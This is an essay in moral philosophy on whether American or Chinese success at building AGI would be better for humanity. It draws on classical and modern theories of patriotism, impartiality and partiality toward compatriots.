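# Impartiality and National Loyalty in Judging Which Country's Success Is Good for Humanity

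## The question and the terms it needs

People who try to weigh everyone's interests equally often conclude that one particular country should be the first to develop a powerful technology, and quite often that country is their own. The leading current case is the contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Effective altruists have debated this case at length. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, counted impartially, and acting on the answer.

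On 22 February 2025, a user called ScienceMon asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, how sure other members were that it would be better for America to reach AGI before China. ScienceMon thought this belief was widespread among American effective altruists and wanted to know whether evidence supported it or whether it was just "patriotism in disguise".

The question came with a challenge to say how you would convince an open-minded Chinese citizen. ScienceMon imagined that such a person might reply that over the past thirty years the Chinese government has done more for its citizens than the American government has done for Americans. This imagined citizen grew up in a village without electricity and is now a software engineer. The citizen might add that China treats commerce as a means to a wealthy communism, so it is more prepared to look after workers who lose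 their jobs to machines. American law treats corporations as persons, which could give AI systems political leverage once they manage corporations. China is already ahead of American governments in governing with AI. Finally, the United States expanded when a technologically superior civilisation exterminated a simpler one, which is roughly what people fear AI will do to humanity. These arguments vary considerably in quality, and ScienceMon later agreed that they were oversimplified, but the challenge doesn't depend on them.

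It depends on the Chinese citizen not sharing the American's loyalty. "It's my country" gives her no reason to want America to win, so the American has to find reasons she could hold too. Failing to convince her wouldn't prove the American biased, because she may have loyalties of her own, and ScienceMon granted that she would have absorbed plenty of pro-China propaganda.

Non-Americans have this worry too. OscarD (2025), writing as a non-American with plenty of American friends, asks in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* whether his support for the United States is "just selfish and downstream of my personal circumstances". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) On LessWrong, a related forum, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* takes the position of a citizen of neither country, and in June 2026 another writer was still asking whether a Chinese win would be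 much worse.

### Three claims in one sentence

A person who says "America should win" may mean any of these:

- I may favour my country because it is mine.
- My country's success would be best for everyone.
- I should help my country win.

Each of the three can be true while the other two are false, but it's easy to move from one to another without noticing. We can see the differences by varying the facts around Ida, an engineer whose country is racing a single rival to AGI.

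Suppose first that people are morally allowed to favour their own country, as most of us assume when we pay for our own country's hospitals before anyone else's. Suppose too that Ida's government plans to use AGI to bully its neighbours. Then Ida is allowed to favour her country because it is hers, but its success would be bad for the world, and the harm is grave enough that she shouldn't help it succeed.

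Now suppose that nobody may favour a country just because it is their own, and that Ida's government would share the benefits of AGI while the rival would hoard them. Her country's success would then be best for everyone, but it still might not follow that she should help. Her country could be so far ahead that her work would only speed it up and raise the risk of accidents.

In the final case, favouritism is still ruled out, and the two governments are equally likely to use AGI well. Ida has signed a fair contract with her country's laboratory, and years of her colleagues' work depend on her part of the project. She should help her country win, at least until the contract runs out, because she promised. A foreigner with the same contract would have the same duty.

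The claims bear on each other. If a country's success would be best for everyone, that is some reason to help it, provided that the help makes a difference and doesn't do more harm than good. But showing that the help would meet those conditions takes a separate argument.

People combine these claims differently. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose account of patriotism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) discusses, conceded that patriotism might require him to work for a national enterprise whose success was not in mankind's best interests. His position combines loyalty with a duty to help, and does not claim that the world gains. The effective altruists ScienceMon had in mind assert that the world gains and disclaim the loyalty. The suspicion is that loyalty led them to that assertion anyway. This report uses "disguised patriotism" to mean a preference for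 one's own country that comes from loyalty but that the person presents, often sincerely, as concern for humanity.

### Impartiality, and reasons that travel

Impartiality here means giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter whose they are. National partiality means giving extra weight to one's own country or compatriots because they are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes up a broader definition from the philosopher Bernard Gert. He counts a person as impartial in some respect toward some group if and only if what she does in that respect is not affected by which members of the group gain or lose. So we can't say whether someone is impartial without specifying toward whom and in what respect. A professor with five children may be impartial among job candidates and among her own children, yet still put her children ahead of other people's.

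Someone who is impartial in the moral sense can also have a preference about who wins. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which only one person could be saved, either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, and said that one should save Fénelon because his writings would benefit thousands. Many people find that verdict repugnant, but it illustrates the distinction, because Godwin preferred Fénelon without holding that an archbishop's interests count for more than a chambermaid's. Similarly, someone can want America to reach AGI first because of what America would do with it, and still count an American life and a Chinese life the same.

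Philosophers have a pair of terms for the difference between this kind of reason and loyalty. An agent-neutral reason holds for everyone alike. An agent-relative reason holds for a person because of that person's own ties or position, and not for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the distinction, which goes back to Thomas Nagel, with a phone call. Suppose that I have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The principle behind my reason could be either of these:

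1. For every person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
2. For every person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the "someone" principle, it is incidental that she is my friend, because I would have the same reason if a stranger were equally pleased. The friendship is essential under the "*p*'s friend" principle. A reason is agent-relative if *p*, the person who has the reason, is mentioned again in the condition after "if".

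Replacing the friend with a country makes the problem of the Chinese citizen precise. The principle becomes "If *A* will help *p*'s country, *p* has reason to promote *A*," which is universal because it applies to every person on earth. It gives an American reason to help America and a Chinese engineer just as much reason to help China. An American who relies on it therefore has no grounds for telling the engineer that she is backing the wrong side.

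The American might instead try "if *A* will help America, everyone has reason to promote *A*". That condition does not contain *p*, so the principle is agent-neutral in form. But the principle contains a proper name, which makes it what philosophers call non-general, and the Chinese citizen will ask why the name should be America's. An answer that could satisfy her has to replace the name with a property that countries may have or lack, such as limits on what rulers can do or a willingness to share wealth. The dispute is then about which country has the property, and evidence can bear on it.

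None of this settles whether agent-relative reasons of loyalty are good reasons. Henry Sidgwick held that from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than another's, and that a rational being must aim at the good generally. Nagel agrees that everyone's good matters equally from that point of view, but doubts that this should dominate our practical reasoning, since each of us also has our own life to live.

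### Patriotism, nationalism, cosmopolitanism

Patriotism is love of and loyalty to one's country, with special concern for its good. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson lists four elements: special affection for one's own country, a sense of personal identification with it, special concern for its well-being, and willingness to sacrifice for its good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the last is arguably redundant, since special concern already implies some willingness to sacrifice. People who identify with their country feel pride at its achievements and shame at its crimes.

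The list does not include the belief that one's country is better than others, or that its victories are good for the world. A patriot could therefore love her country and still judge, with regret, that a rival would use AGI better.

Nationalism is centrally a set of beliefs, whereas patriotism is an attitude or a trait of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* lists three of these beliefs: that nations are real and valuable, that their members owe each other special duties, and that nations have a claim to govern themselves. These special duties are associative duties, which people owe to others because of a relationship they share, such as friendship or citizenship.

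In everyday talk, people draw the line differently and in their own favor, calling themselves patriots and others nationalists. Philosophers don't agree on a better line. One proposal is that patriots are loyal to a country and nationalists to an ethnic or cultural people. The entry on nationalism argues that this works only if one defines "nation" narrowly. It finds a sharper difference in self-government, since a patriot, unlike a nationalist, can believe that outsiders would govern the country best. For a contest between two large states that already govern themselves, "patriotism" is usually the better word.

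Cosmopolitanism is the view that all people are the ultimate units of moral concern, whatever their country. It is traditionally traced to Diogenes the Cynic, who, when asked where he belonged, called himself a citizen of the world.

### What effective altruists commit themselves to

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defines effective altruism in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively understands the good in "impartial welfarist terms", meaning that well-being is what counts and everyone's counts equally.

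He makes "equally" precise. Two worlds that contain exactly the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with the people in the other so that both members of every pair have the same well-being. For example, if a farmer in Iowa and a farmer in Henan swapped levels of well-being and nothing else changed, the world would be neither better nor worse. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, list nationality, along with race and gender, among the things that make no difference.

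MacAskill says explicitly that the definition of effective altruism excludes views that give more weight to the well-being of co-nationals. He wanted to allow for many moral outlooks, but a definition that admitted any view of the good would let white supremacists count as effective altruists. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent favoured including welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent were against.

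That leaves a lot open, including several things that matter for AGI:

- The condition compares only worlds with the same people in them. Who develops AGI, and how, will presumably affect who is ever born, and for those comparisons one needs a theory of population ethics, which MacAskill leaves to each effective altruist. He also leaves open how to weigh the well-being of animals.
- It allows extra weight for the worse-off. Someone who holds such a view could care more about a benefit to a poor Chinese villager than about the same benefit to a rich American, or the other way round if their fortunes were reversed, without any regard to nationality.
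- It says nothing about how much anyone must sacrifice. Effective altruism is a project and doesn't claim to be the whole of morality, so an effective altruist can be a patriot in the rest of her life.
- MacAskill and Pummer add that one should pursue the good "without violating constraints", and among the possible constraints they mention obligations to put friends and family ahead of strangers. They don't say whether compatriots belong in that group. If they do, national partiality comes back as a limit on how one may pursue the good, after the definition has shut it out of the good itself.

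An effective altruist can't present extra weight for Americans as a finding about what does the most good. This makes ScienceMon's question uncomfortable, because someone who says she is speaking for everyone's good can't answer, as a self-declared patriot could, "yes, it's patriotism, so what?"

### Whose success, and success at what

"Winning" has at least three meanings. A country may be the first to build AGI. It may hold a lasting lead, so that its rivals stay behind for years. Or it may gain control over others, so that they can no longer refuse what it wants. Control could bring lock-in, where one set of rulers, institutions or values becomes permanent or nearly so.

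ScienceMon asked only about being first. The imagined Chinese citizen's replies are mostly about how a country would run a society transformed by AI, which matters to foreigners mainly if being first leads to lasting influence over them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds that the more important one thinks AI will be, the more important it is that "the free world" get it first. That claim also depends on being first bringing a lasting advantage. If the rival arrives three months later with an equally good system and nothing irreversible has happened in between, it matters much less who was first. OscarD asks instead about China becoming the "dominant player", which is a different and usually more serious prospect. A person can, without contradiction, want America to be first by a narrow margin and want no country ever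 to be in control.

The winner's identity is just as unclear. The philosopher John Kleinig describes a country as a land, a people, a culture, a history and a network of institutions, and that is what patriots love. Firms or government laboratories, rather than countries in this sense, train AI systems, and the person who decides what to do with the result may be a chief executive, a president or a party leader. MacIntyre insists that the patriot's loyalty is to the nation as a project and not to whoever holds power, so someone can love America and still dread what a given American president would do with AGI.

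The words people use tend to hide this. "America" and "China" name countries, "CCP" a party, and "USG" a government. "The free world" names a group of countries by a property that any of them could lose. Even the Chinese citizen's list moves from a government's record to the legal standing of corporations to the founding of a nation. If someone infers from the merits of a country's constitution that its leading firm will behave well, or from a leader's cruelty that his people's values are bad, the argument is missing steps, which people readily fill in out of loyalty or hostility.

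The judgment therefore starts by settling whose interests count, whether compatriots' interests may count for more, and then over what period they count. The next step is to compare what the countries would probably do with AGI, naming the government, firm or leader in question, and to weigh the difference against the harm from the race itself. The last step before deciding what to do is to check whether loyalty has biased any of these answers.

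## May a person count their own country for more?

A person can believe that everyone matters equally and still think she should do more for some people than others. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains how a nationalist can hold both beliefs. The nationalist grants that a foreigner's life is worth as much as a compatriot's, but claims to have an agent-relative reason to favour the compatriot. So the dispute is about whether being compatriots gives people such a reason, as being parent and child does.

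### Mozi and Mencius

Chinese philosophers were arguing about this more than two thousand years ago. Mozi taught in the fifth century BC, when the Chinese states were often at war. He asked where the world's worst harms come from, and his examples included large states attacking small ones and the strong robbing the weak. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People attack other states because they care about their own state and not about the others.
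2. If they cared for other people's states as they do for their own, nobody would launch such an attack.
3. People should adopt the attitude that prevents the worst harms.
4. So people should care for other states as for their own.

Mozi's argument is weakest where it moves from preventing attacks to equal care. A ruler who cares only a little about the neighbouring state, or who thinks conquest is wrong, will also leave it alone, and he can still spend his grain on his own people. Mozi's evidence about war is a good reason to limit what partial people may do, but a weaker one to give up partiality.

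Mozi also imagined a man leaving for battle who must put his parents, wife and children in a friend's care. One friend looks after other people's families as he does his own, and another looks after only his own. Mozi thought that even people who mock impartial care would pick the impartial friend, and so contradict their own words. But the man picks that friend because he is partial to his own family. His choice shows only that he wants other people to be impartial, which an egoist would want as well. It's still a little embarrassing for him to rely on an attitude he refuses to adopt.

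Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, said that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. Yi Zhi, a follower of Mozi, held that care should have no degrees, although it begins with one's parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi believed that people love a neighbour's baby as much as their own brother's. On the usual reading, Mencius thought that love for one's family is the single root of all other concern, so concern should be strongest for kin and weaker for people more distant. But it still extends to strangers. In his best-known example, anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, no matter whose child it was.

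Mencius could be right about how people learn to care but wrong about how they should care once they have learned. Many people first learn fairness by squabbling with their siblings, but that doesn't make it more acceptable to cheat a stranger. Graded love also fits families better than states, since most of a person's compatriots are strangers to her, just as foreigners are. When King Hui of Liang asked how to profit his state, Mencius told him not to talk of profit. A Confucian who wants to rank unknown compatriots above foreigners needs to appeal to some tie other than affection.

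### Godwin's mother and Sidgwick's list

William Godwin imagined a fire from which one can save only an archbishop or a chambermaid, and he argued for saving the archbishop. The case is harder if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother, but Godwin kept his verdict and asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could overturn it. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, retells the story and notes that people now use it more often against impartiality, because so few can accept Godwin's conclusion.

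Godwin assumes that the value of each life settles whom to save. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree that the archbishop's life is worth more to the world and still save her mother. But this does not yet justify favoring her country. Her mother raised her, and she has known her mother all her life. If we replace the mother with a stranger who has the same passport, the pull to save that person is far weaker. Goodin remarks that the best arguments for partiality appeal to personal attachments that shape people's sense of self, and that they apply very weakly, if at all, to impersonal links such as race or nationality.

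Henry Sidgwick tried to keep both Godwin's starting point and most of our ordinary duties. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he described the common-sense view that we should be especially kind first to our parents, spouses and children, then to other relatives, benefactors, friends, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and then, "perhaps", to people of our own race. He argued that a utilitarian can endorse these special duties because of their results. Most of us have the power and knowledge to do much good to only a few people, so it is better for everyone if we concentrate our kindness on those few.

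This reason for partiality holds only while the facts support it, so it doesn't justify helping only people nearby when a person can easily help someone far away. The fact that a preference feels natural to nearly everyone is also weak evidence that it is right. The end of Sidgwick's list shows that the common sense of his day recommended favouring one's own race alongside one's own countrymen.

### Does morality begin with loyalty?

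MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, gives the best-known argument that loyalty comes first. He begins by distinguishing patriotism from supporting one's country because it champions some great ideal. In the First World War, for example, Max Weber supported Germany for the sake of *Kultur* and Émile Durkheim supported France for the sake of civilisation. Anyone can take up the cause of civilisation, but only the French can be patriotic about France. A patriot values her country's achievements partly because they are her country's, so identical achievements elsewhere would not move her in the same way.

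The argument itself is this:

1. People learn moral rules only in the form that some particular community gives them.
2. What justifies those rules is the goods that people enjoy in the life of particular communities.
3. People become moral, and stay moral, only because those around them expect it and help them.
4. So a person cut off from her community would probably lose her grip on morality, and loyalty to that community is a precondition of being moral at all.

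MacIntyre says everything depends on whether these premises are true, and he presents himself as clarifying a dispute rather than taking a side. Birondo, in *Patriotism and Character*, quotes the philosopher Igor Primoratz's remark that readers of MacIntyre's other work will take this neutrality "with a grain of salt".

Stephen Nathanson replies that even if people learn morality from a group and owe that group their loyalty, the group could be a family, a town or a religion. This seems decisive against MacIntyre's argument as it stands. A child in Texas learns not to lie from her parents and perhaps from her church, and the United States has little to do with it. MacIntyre might answer that the family and the church belong to a national way of life. But they also belong to wider ones, such as Christianity, and he would need to explain why loyalty is owed to the nation rather than to one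 of those.

He also criticizes patriots who accept impartial limits on their loyalty. He says that to its critics such patriotism looks "emasculated", because it fails just when a country needs it. If two communities need the same land to survive, an impartial judge counts everyone equally, whereas a patriot has to side with her own community. A state also needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging impartially whether each war is just. This shows that a state benefits from loyal citizens, and even an impartial person might want it to have some, but a soldier's usefulness to his country doesn't make his cause right.

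MacIntyre accepts that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger". His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the 1944 plot to kill Hitler. Von Trott had chosen to work inside the regime because he wanted to remove Hitler without destroying the Germany founded in 1871, but this unavoidably strengthened the Nazi cause as well. MacIntyre says the same of impartial morality, because it leaves every social tie open to criticism that might dissolve it.

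His defence also covers fewer countries than one might expect. He says patriotism is irrational toward a nation that has replaced its real history with a largely fictitious one, or whose members are held together only by mutual self-interest. He believes all modern bureaucratic states tend toward the second condition.

### What citizens share

Other defenders of partiality argue from the relation between citizens, which they compare to friendship, rather than from the origin of morality. Someone who says she owes her friend no special concern shows that, for her, the friendship is over. On this view, the duty is part of the relationship and needs no further justification.

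Andrew Mason argued in 1997 that citizenship is valuable in itself because it gives people equal status in a body that controls much of their lives, and the chance to take some part in shaping its laws. He thinks that part of being a citizen is having an obligation to put fellow citizens' needs first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Primoratz's objection that Mason's view has implausible implications. Suppose a woman obeys the law and cares about people everywhere, but denies that she owes her compatriots anything extra. Mason would have to say that she has stopped being a citizen, and that if she thinks no citizen owes compatriots anything extra, she has misunderstood what citizenship is. He would also have to say that if she finds two strangers in mortal danger, one of them a compatriot, and can save only one, she has a duty to save the compatriot.

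The comparison with friendship seems to fail here. Mason could make the narrower claim that citizens owe each other priority only when they act together, through laws and budgets. That would leave the rescuer free to save either stranger. Even this duty would exist only where citizens really have equal standing, so it would give the subjects of a dictatorship little reason to favour one another.

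Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, grounds the duty in national identity instead. He holds that an attachment can support special duties if it has value in itself and injustice isn't fundamental to it, and he thinks national attachments meet both conditions. National identity also helps people pursue joint projects such as democracy and social justice. But he requires people to balance their partiality against human rights and fair dealing with outsiders.

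Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether national partiality is more like partiality to one's family or to one's race. His answer depends on what people have done together. A couple who have spent twenty years raising children and nursing each other through illness have reason to care specially for each other because of that history, not only because of future benefits. Compatriots who have built something good together, such as honest courts or a public health service, have a similar reason, though a weaker one because each has dealt with so few of the others. What they did together must have been good, since gang members don't earn a special claim on one another through years of robbing people.

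This is more convincing than an appeal to citizenship alone, but it doesn't single out the country. American and Soviet health workers both helped to eradicate smallpox, so Hurka's principle gives them some reason to favour each other over compatriots who took no part. He could accept that, but the country would then be one of several groups with which a person shares a history, and how much it counted would depend on its record.

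### Patriotism within limits

Marcia Baron and Nathanson defend patriotism within the limits of impartial morality. Baron distinguishes two levels of thinking. At the first, an American may put American interests first in some everyday matters, within limits. At the second, she should judge impartially which attachments are worth having and how far they should extend. She must then allow a Cuban to put Cuba first to the same extent. Nathanson compares this position to the Ten Commandments, which are mostly impartial rules but also tell people to honour their own father and mother.

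A moderate patriot will fight for her country only in a just war. She keeps some concern for foreigners, which sometimes outweighs her concern for compatriots, and she withdraws her support if the country falls short of certain standards.

Baron also raises a dilemma for MacIntyre, which Birondo sets out. If a patriot may consider only her own community's interests, patriotism isn't a virtue. If she may consider other things too, she has to step outside her community to weigh them, which takes her to the impartial standpoint that MacIntyre wanted to do without.

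Birondo looks for a position between the two in Aristotle's account of friendship. A good person wishes her friend well for his own sake because she sees good character in him, and she may later discover that she was wrong about him. A patriot's loyalty could similarly respond to what her country is like, without first being justified by an impartial theory. This is an attractive picture of loyalty, but it's less clear that it helps when two countries' interests collide, because I can't judge from my friend's good character how much a stranger should lose for his sake.

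The moderate position has a gap too. McMahan points out that the principle "everyone should be loyal to their own nation" isn't biased toward anybody in particular, so it passes a test that requires only impartial principles. "Everyone should favour their own race" would pass for the same reason. Baron also wants to judge the attachments themselves, but for that she needs an argument about what compatriots are to each other. Primoratz adds that Baron and Nathanson may have shown only that moderate patriotism is unobjectionable. They would need a further argument to show that it is a duty or a virtue.

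### Compatriots as an assignment

Goodin argues that the tie between compatriots has modest moral importance. He starts from the fact that international law lets states treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some respects, which would be odd if compatriots simply counted for more. A state may draft its citizens even if they live abroad, but the long-standing rule is that it may not draft foreigners who live on its territory (although the United States has drafted permanent residents). The British government may requisition a British-registered ship in Dutch waters but not, short of an extreme emergency, a Dutch ship in British waters. States owe their citizens more help than they owe foreigners, but they may also impose more on them.

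One explanation of why people may count their own country for more is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin rejects this because countries don't treat people as such a club would. Guest workers may contribute for years and never get the full benefits of citizens. People born with severe disabilities do get those benefits, and most of us think they should, even if they will always receive more than they contribute.

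He prefers to compare a state to a lifeguard. Everyone on a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people rush into the water, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. So one person is appointed lifeguard and then has a special duty to attempt the rescue. That duty gets all its moral force from the duty everyone already had. In the same way, everyone has duties to everyone else in the world, the work goes better if they divide it, and they use national borders to do so.

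On this view, a government may press its own citizens' claims because other people have governments to press theirs. But some people have no government to do this, either because they are refugees or because their government is unable or unwilling to protect them. All states together become responsible for these people, and Goodin says it would be wrong for any state to disadvantage them by pressing its own citizens' claims strongly.

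McMahan replies that even when theories of this kind identify our duties correctly, they give the wrong reason for them. No parent thinks that she is responsible for her child because the arrangement is administratively efficient, or that her responsibility would end if another arrangement were better for children in general. This argument is convincing about parents but much less so about compatriots, and Goodin is content to conclude that compatriots are "not so very special after all".

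McMahan's factual objection is a stronger challenge to the existing division of labour. Rich people can often do more for the very poor in other countries than their own families and compatriots can, because the rich can pay for the food and medicine the poor need. If efficiency justifies leaving each country to look after its own, it also requires rich countries to send much more help abroad than they do.

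### Shared traits, fair play and gratitude

McMahan asks whether compatriots have duties to each other that don't depend on efficiency in this way. He doesn't think such duties can come from what compatriots have in common, such as language, religion, customs and values.

People feel warmly toward those they resemble even when the resemblance is trivial. In one experiment, psychologists told subjects that they belonged to a group of people who consistently overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. That was enough to make them favour other members of the group, even if they didn't really belong to it. So the warmth people feel toward compatriots doesn't show that being compatriots matters morally.

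Shared values look like a promising reason to favour compatriots, but they don't follow national borders. For any virtue that people take national pride in, some compatriots lack it and many foreigners have it. People may also admire their national character only because their culture trained them to, which would make their admiration poor evidence of its worth. If the trait really is admirable, it gives everyone the same reason to favour those who have it (an agent-neutral reason), but the patriot was looking for a reason that depends on the country being their own (an agent-relative one).

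McMahan thinks that even if all the members of a nation, and nobody else, shared some admirable value, this could permit them to favour each other but not oblige them to. Two philosophers who value rational argument may perhaps show each other some partiality. But if their shared value created a duty to do so, either of them could end that duty by abandoning the value, for example by converting to mysticism.

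McMahan's own grounds are fair play and gratitude. Compatriots together maintain an economy, a political system and a culture, and someone who benefits from other people's efforts owes them something in return. Each person has also inherited a great deal from the nation, including the language she thinks in and the institutions that make a decent life possible. He believes that she owes the nation gratitude even if it is no better than its neighbours, as people can to unremarkable parents. She owes this gratitude to the nation as a whole, and it gives her a reason to benefit particular compatriots when doing so helps the nation flourish. He notes that these aren't really associative duties, because they come from benefits received and not from a shared identity.

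The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about both grounds. We owe gratitude to people who help us freely and out of concern for our good, but most compatriots obey the law and pay their taxes from habit or prudence, and we have paid for much of what we receive from them. Fairness seems to require a citizen to do her part by obeying the law, which is less than the special concern patriots have in mind. Goodin's examples are a problem for fairness too, since it gives a citizen duties to the guest worker and none to a compatriot who can't contribute. Gratitude covers that compatriot better, because the debt is to the nation, which includes him.

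These objections reduce the duties but don't eliminate them. If an earlier generation of taxpayers paid for a woman's education, she owes something for it, though she may repay most of it by paying for the next generation's schools. She probably still has a real but limited reason to support the institutions and people that supported her.

### Between family and race

Gomberg (1990), in *Patriotism is like racism*, makes the comparison that patriots find most uncomfortable. In outline, the argument against them is:

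1. It is wrong to favour people because they are of one's own race, even for someone who respects everyone's rights.
2. Nationality resembles race in the ways that make this wrong. It usually comes by birth, it links people who are strangers to each other, and it leaves out others who may need help more.
3. So it is wrong to favour people because they are of one's own nation.

To defend favoring her own country, a moderate patriot has to show that nationality differs from race in some way that matters morally. It isn't enough that she accepts limits on how she favors it. A man who harms nobody but gives only to charities for white people also accepts limits, and most of us would still condemn him.

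McMahan grants that nationalism partly resembles racism. Racists usually claim to value some superiority of mind or character, and treat skin colour as a sign of it. But no race has a virtue that all its members share and all outsiders lack. So racists either favour people for their colour, which is obviously insignificant, or pretend that colour is a reliable sign of something better. Nationalists who believe in a superior national character are in nearly the same position, although growing up in the same culture does make compatriots somewhat alike.

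McMahan distinguishes national from racial partiality by what compatriots do together. They usually maintain a common enterprise and live off its benefits, which people don't do merely by being of the same race. Partiality within a race does seem acceptable when its members face persecution and resist it together, but McMahan thinks their shared fate as victims may be what justifies it in that case.

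The comparison with the family also fails. Parents owe care to a particular child because they brought her into the world or chose to raise her. Most compatriots have never met, and any gratitude they owe is to the nation and only indirectly to one another. For this reason, McMahan holds that nationality justifies some partiality, but less than family ties do.

He hopes that nations will change as families have. Clans and dynasties once competed for power and boasted of descent from ancient heroes. Most families in Western societies have given that up, and their members are as devoted to each other as ever.

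Gomberg's comparison therefore works against someone who favours compatriots because they are like her, or just because they are hers, but not against someone who is repaying what she owes to a common enterprise. *Is Patriotism Immoral?* finds several recent arguments for a duty to favour one's own nation inadequate, and suggests that without a good one we should perhaps consider cosmopolitanism. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because if everyone's life has equal worth, anyone who treats people unequally has to give a reason. Fair play is such a reason, though it is too narrow to support a general preference for compatriots.

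### Aid and trade

Suppose Rosa, a nurse in Ohio, has a thousand dollars to give away. She could pay for part of a retraining course for a laid-off American welder she has never met, or for medicine that will save several children in a country she will never visit. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the general conflict, in which one person is needier, another has a special tie to the giver, and the giver can't put both first.

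Mozi and Godwin would send the money abroad. Sidgwick probably would too, now that a good charity can do what an individual in his day usually couldn't. Mencius would want Rosa to look after her own parents first, but his graded love gives her little reason to prefer an unknown welder to an unknown child.

MacIntyre's patriot would have to help the welder if the nation's survival or larger project were at stake, but neither is. Mason's principle favours the welder, unless Mason restricts it to public spending. Hurka's principle also favours the welder, but only by a limited amount, and the children's need is much greater.

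Baron and Nathanson could let Rosa choose the welder, provided that she took the children seriously, or let the children's need prevail. Goodin would ask whether the children's own government is looking after them. If it can't or won't, everyone, including Rosa's government, is already partly responsible for them. McMahan leaves a lot of room for partiality in gifts that nobody is obliged to make, so his view would permit choosing the welder. Gomberg's comparison rules out choosing him just because he is American, as it would rule out choosing him because he is white.

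None of these philosophers says how much more a compatriot may count. But if the medicine does fifty times as much good as the course, Rosa would have to give the welder's interests more than fifty times the weight of the children's for the course to be the better choice. Moderate patriots can hardly defend so large a weight, and a small extra weight changes the answer only when the benefits are nearly equal. If Rosa may still choose the welder, the reason is that the gift is optional.

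Now suppose Rosa can vote on a tariff that would save five hundred jobs in American shoe factories but eliminate a thousand in a poorer country. The case for partiality is stronger here, because her government is acting for its citizens, as in Mason's narrower principle, and the American shoe workers have contributed to the common enterprise. But fair play requires only that she not abandon those workers. She could instead support a tax on the people who gain from cheap imported shoes, to fund new jobs and training.

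Goodin would let her government bargain for its own side if the foreign workers have a competent government doing the same for them. Miller would require the terms of trade to be fair to those workers. It also matters whether the tariff harms them or only stops benefiting them, because people who accept partiality in giving benefits usually accept much less of it in causing harm.

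## Does permitted partiality cover a technology that affects everyone?

Rosa's gift and her tariff vote affected a few thousand people at most. AGI could affect everyone, including billions of people whose countries aren't trying to build it. Even if the case for partiality succeeds, and an American owes other Americans something extra because of what they have built together, she needs a further argument to conclude that an American victory would be better for humanity, or that she may help bring one about.

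### Judging an outcome and acting on it

Two mothers have sons competing for the same scholarship. Each has good reason to help her own son prepare, and neither does anything wrong by hoping that he wins. But if the selection committee asked one of them which boy would make better use of the money, "mine, because he's my son" wouldn't answer the question, since their relationship isn't evidence about which result would be better.

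The same is true of countries. An agent-relative reason can affect what Ida, the engineer whose country is racing a rival, may do for her country, but it can't make her country's victory better for humanity, because humanity includes people who don't share her reason. McMahan points out that a special relation is an objective fact that people outside it can recognise, even though it matters less to them. So a Chinese engineer can agree that an American has a reason to favour America and still think that an American victory would be worse for the world.

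A defender of partiality could reply that how good an outcome is depends on who is judging it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs can vary with the evaluator's position in it. For example, a man who has killed someone may have to regard what happened as worse than a bystander must, because he did it. When a child drowns, the outcome may be worse relative to her mother than relative to a stranger. If citizenship is another such position, an American victory could be better relative to Americans, and loyalty would belong in the judgment of the outcome after all.

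This view is coherent, and it fits how people feel about their own children. But an American who relies on it means only "better relative to Americans" when she says that an American victory would be better, and the Chinese engineer means only "better relative to the Chinese" when he says the same of a Chinese victory. Both claims can be true, so they no longer disagree. She has to give up most of what she wanted to say, because she can't tell him that he is mistaken or claim to be speaking for humanity.

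She would also be outside effective altruism, since MacAskill's definition excludes any good that varies with nationality. She would still have to show that citizenship is one of the positions that change an outcome's value, because otherwise a racist could make the same claim about race.

### Benefits, rescues and harms

Loyalty might still affect what Ida may do. McMahan thinks how much partiality is permitted depends on whether a person is giving benefits, preventing harm or causing it.

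Partiality has the most room when people give benefits. A father may buy his daughter an expensive present even though the money would do more good if spent on toys for poorer children. Since nobody is obliged to give such presents, McMahan puts no limit on partiality here. Partiality is limited when a benefit should be given according to need, merit or a public purpose. An official who gives a government job to his cousin over a better-qualified applicant is guilty of nepotism, however much he loves his cousin.

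Preventing harm leaves less room for partiality. Most people believe that a parent who can't save everyone may save her own child rather than two children she doesn't know. But few would say she may save her own child rather than a thousand others.

Partiality does very little to justify causing harm. A parent may not kill an innocent child to get the organs that would save her own two children. McMahan thinks partiality counts for least when someone uses the harm as a means, as in this case. He also thinks the restrictions are probably stricter on harming others for the sake of compatriots than for the sake of family, because the tie to compatriots is weaker.

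Supporters of a national AGI project usually say it will provide benefits, such as cures and wealth, or prevent harm, such as domination by a dictatorship. It may well do both. But if racing makes a disastrous accident more likely, it also exposes people everywhere to harm. A man who makes fireworks in his flat for his daughter's birthday needn't give a present to every child in the building. But it doesn't follow that he may run a greater risk of burning the building down because the fireworks are for his own daughter.

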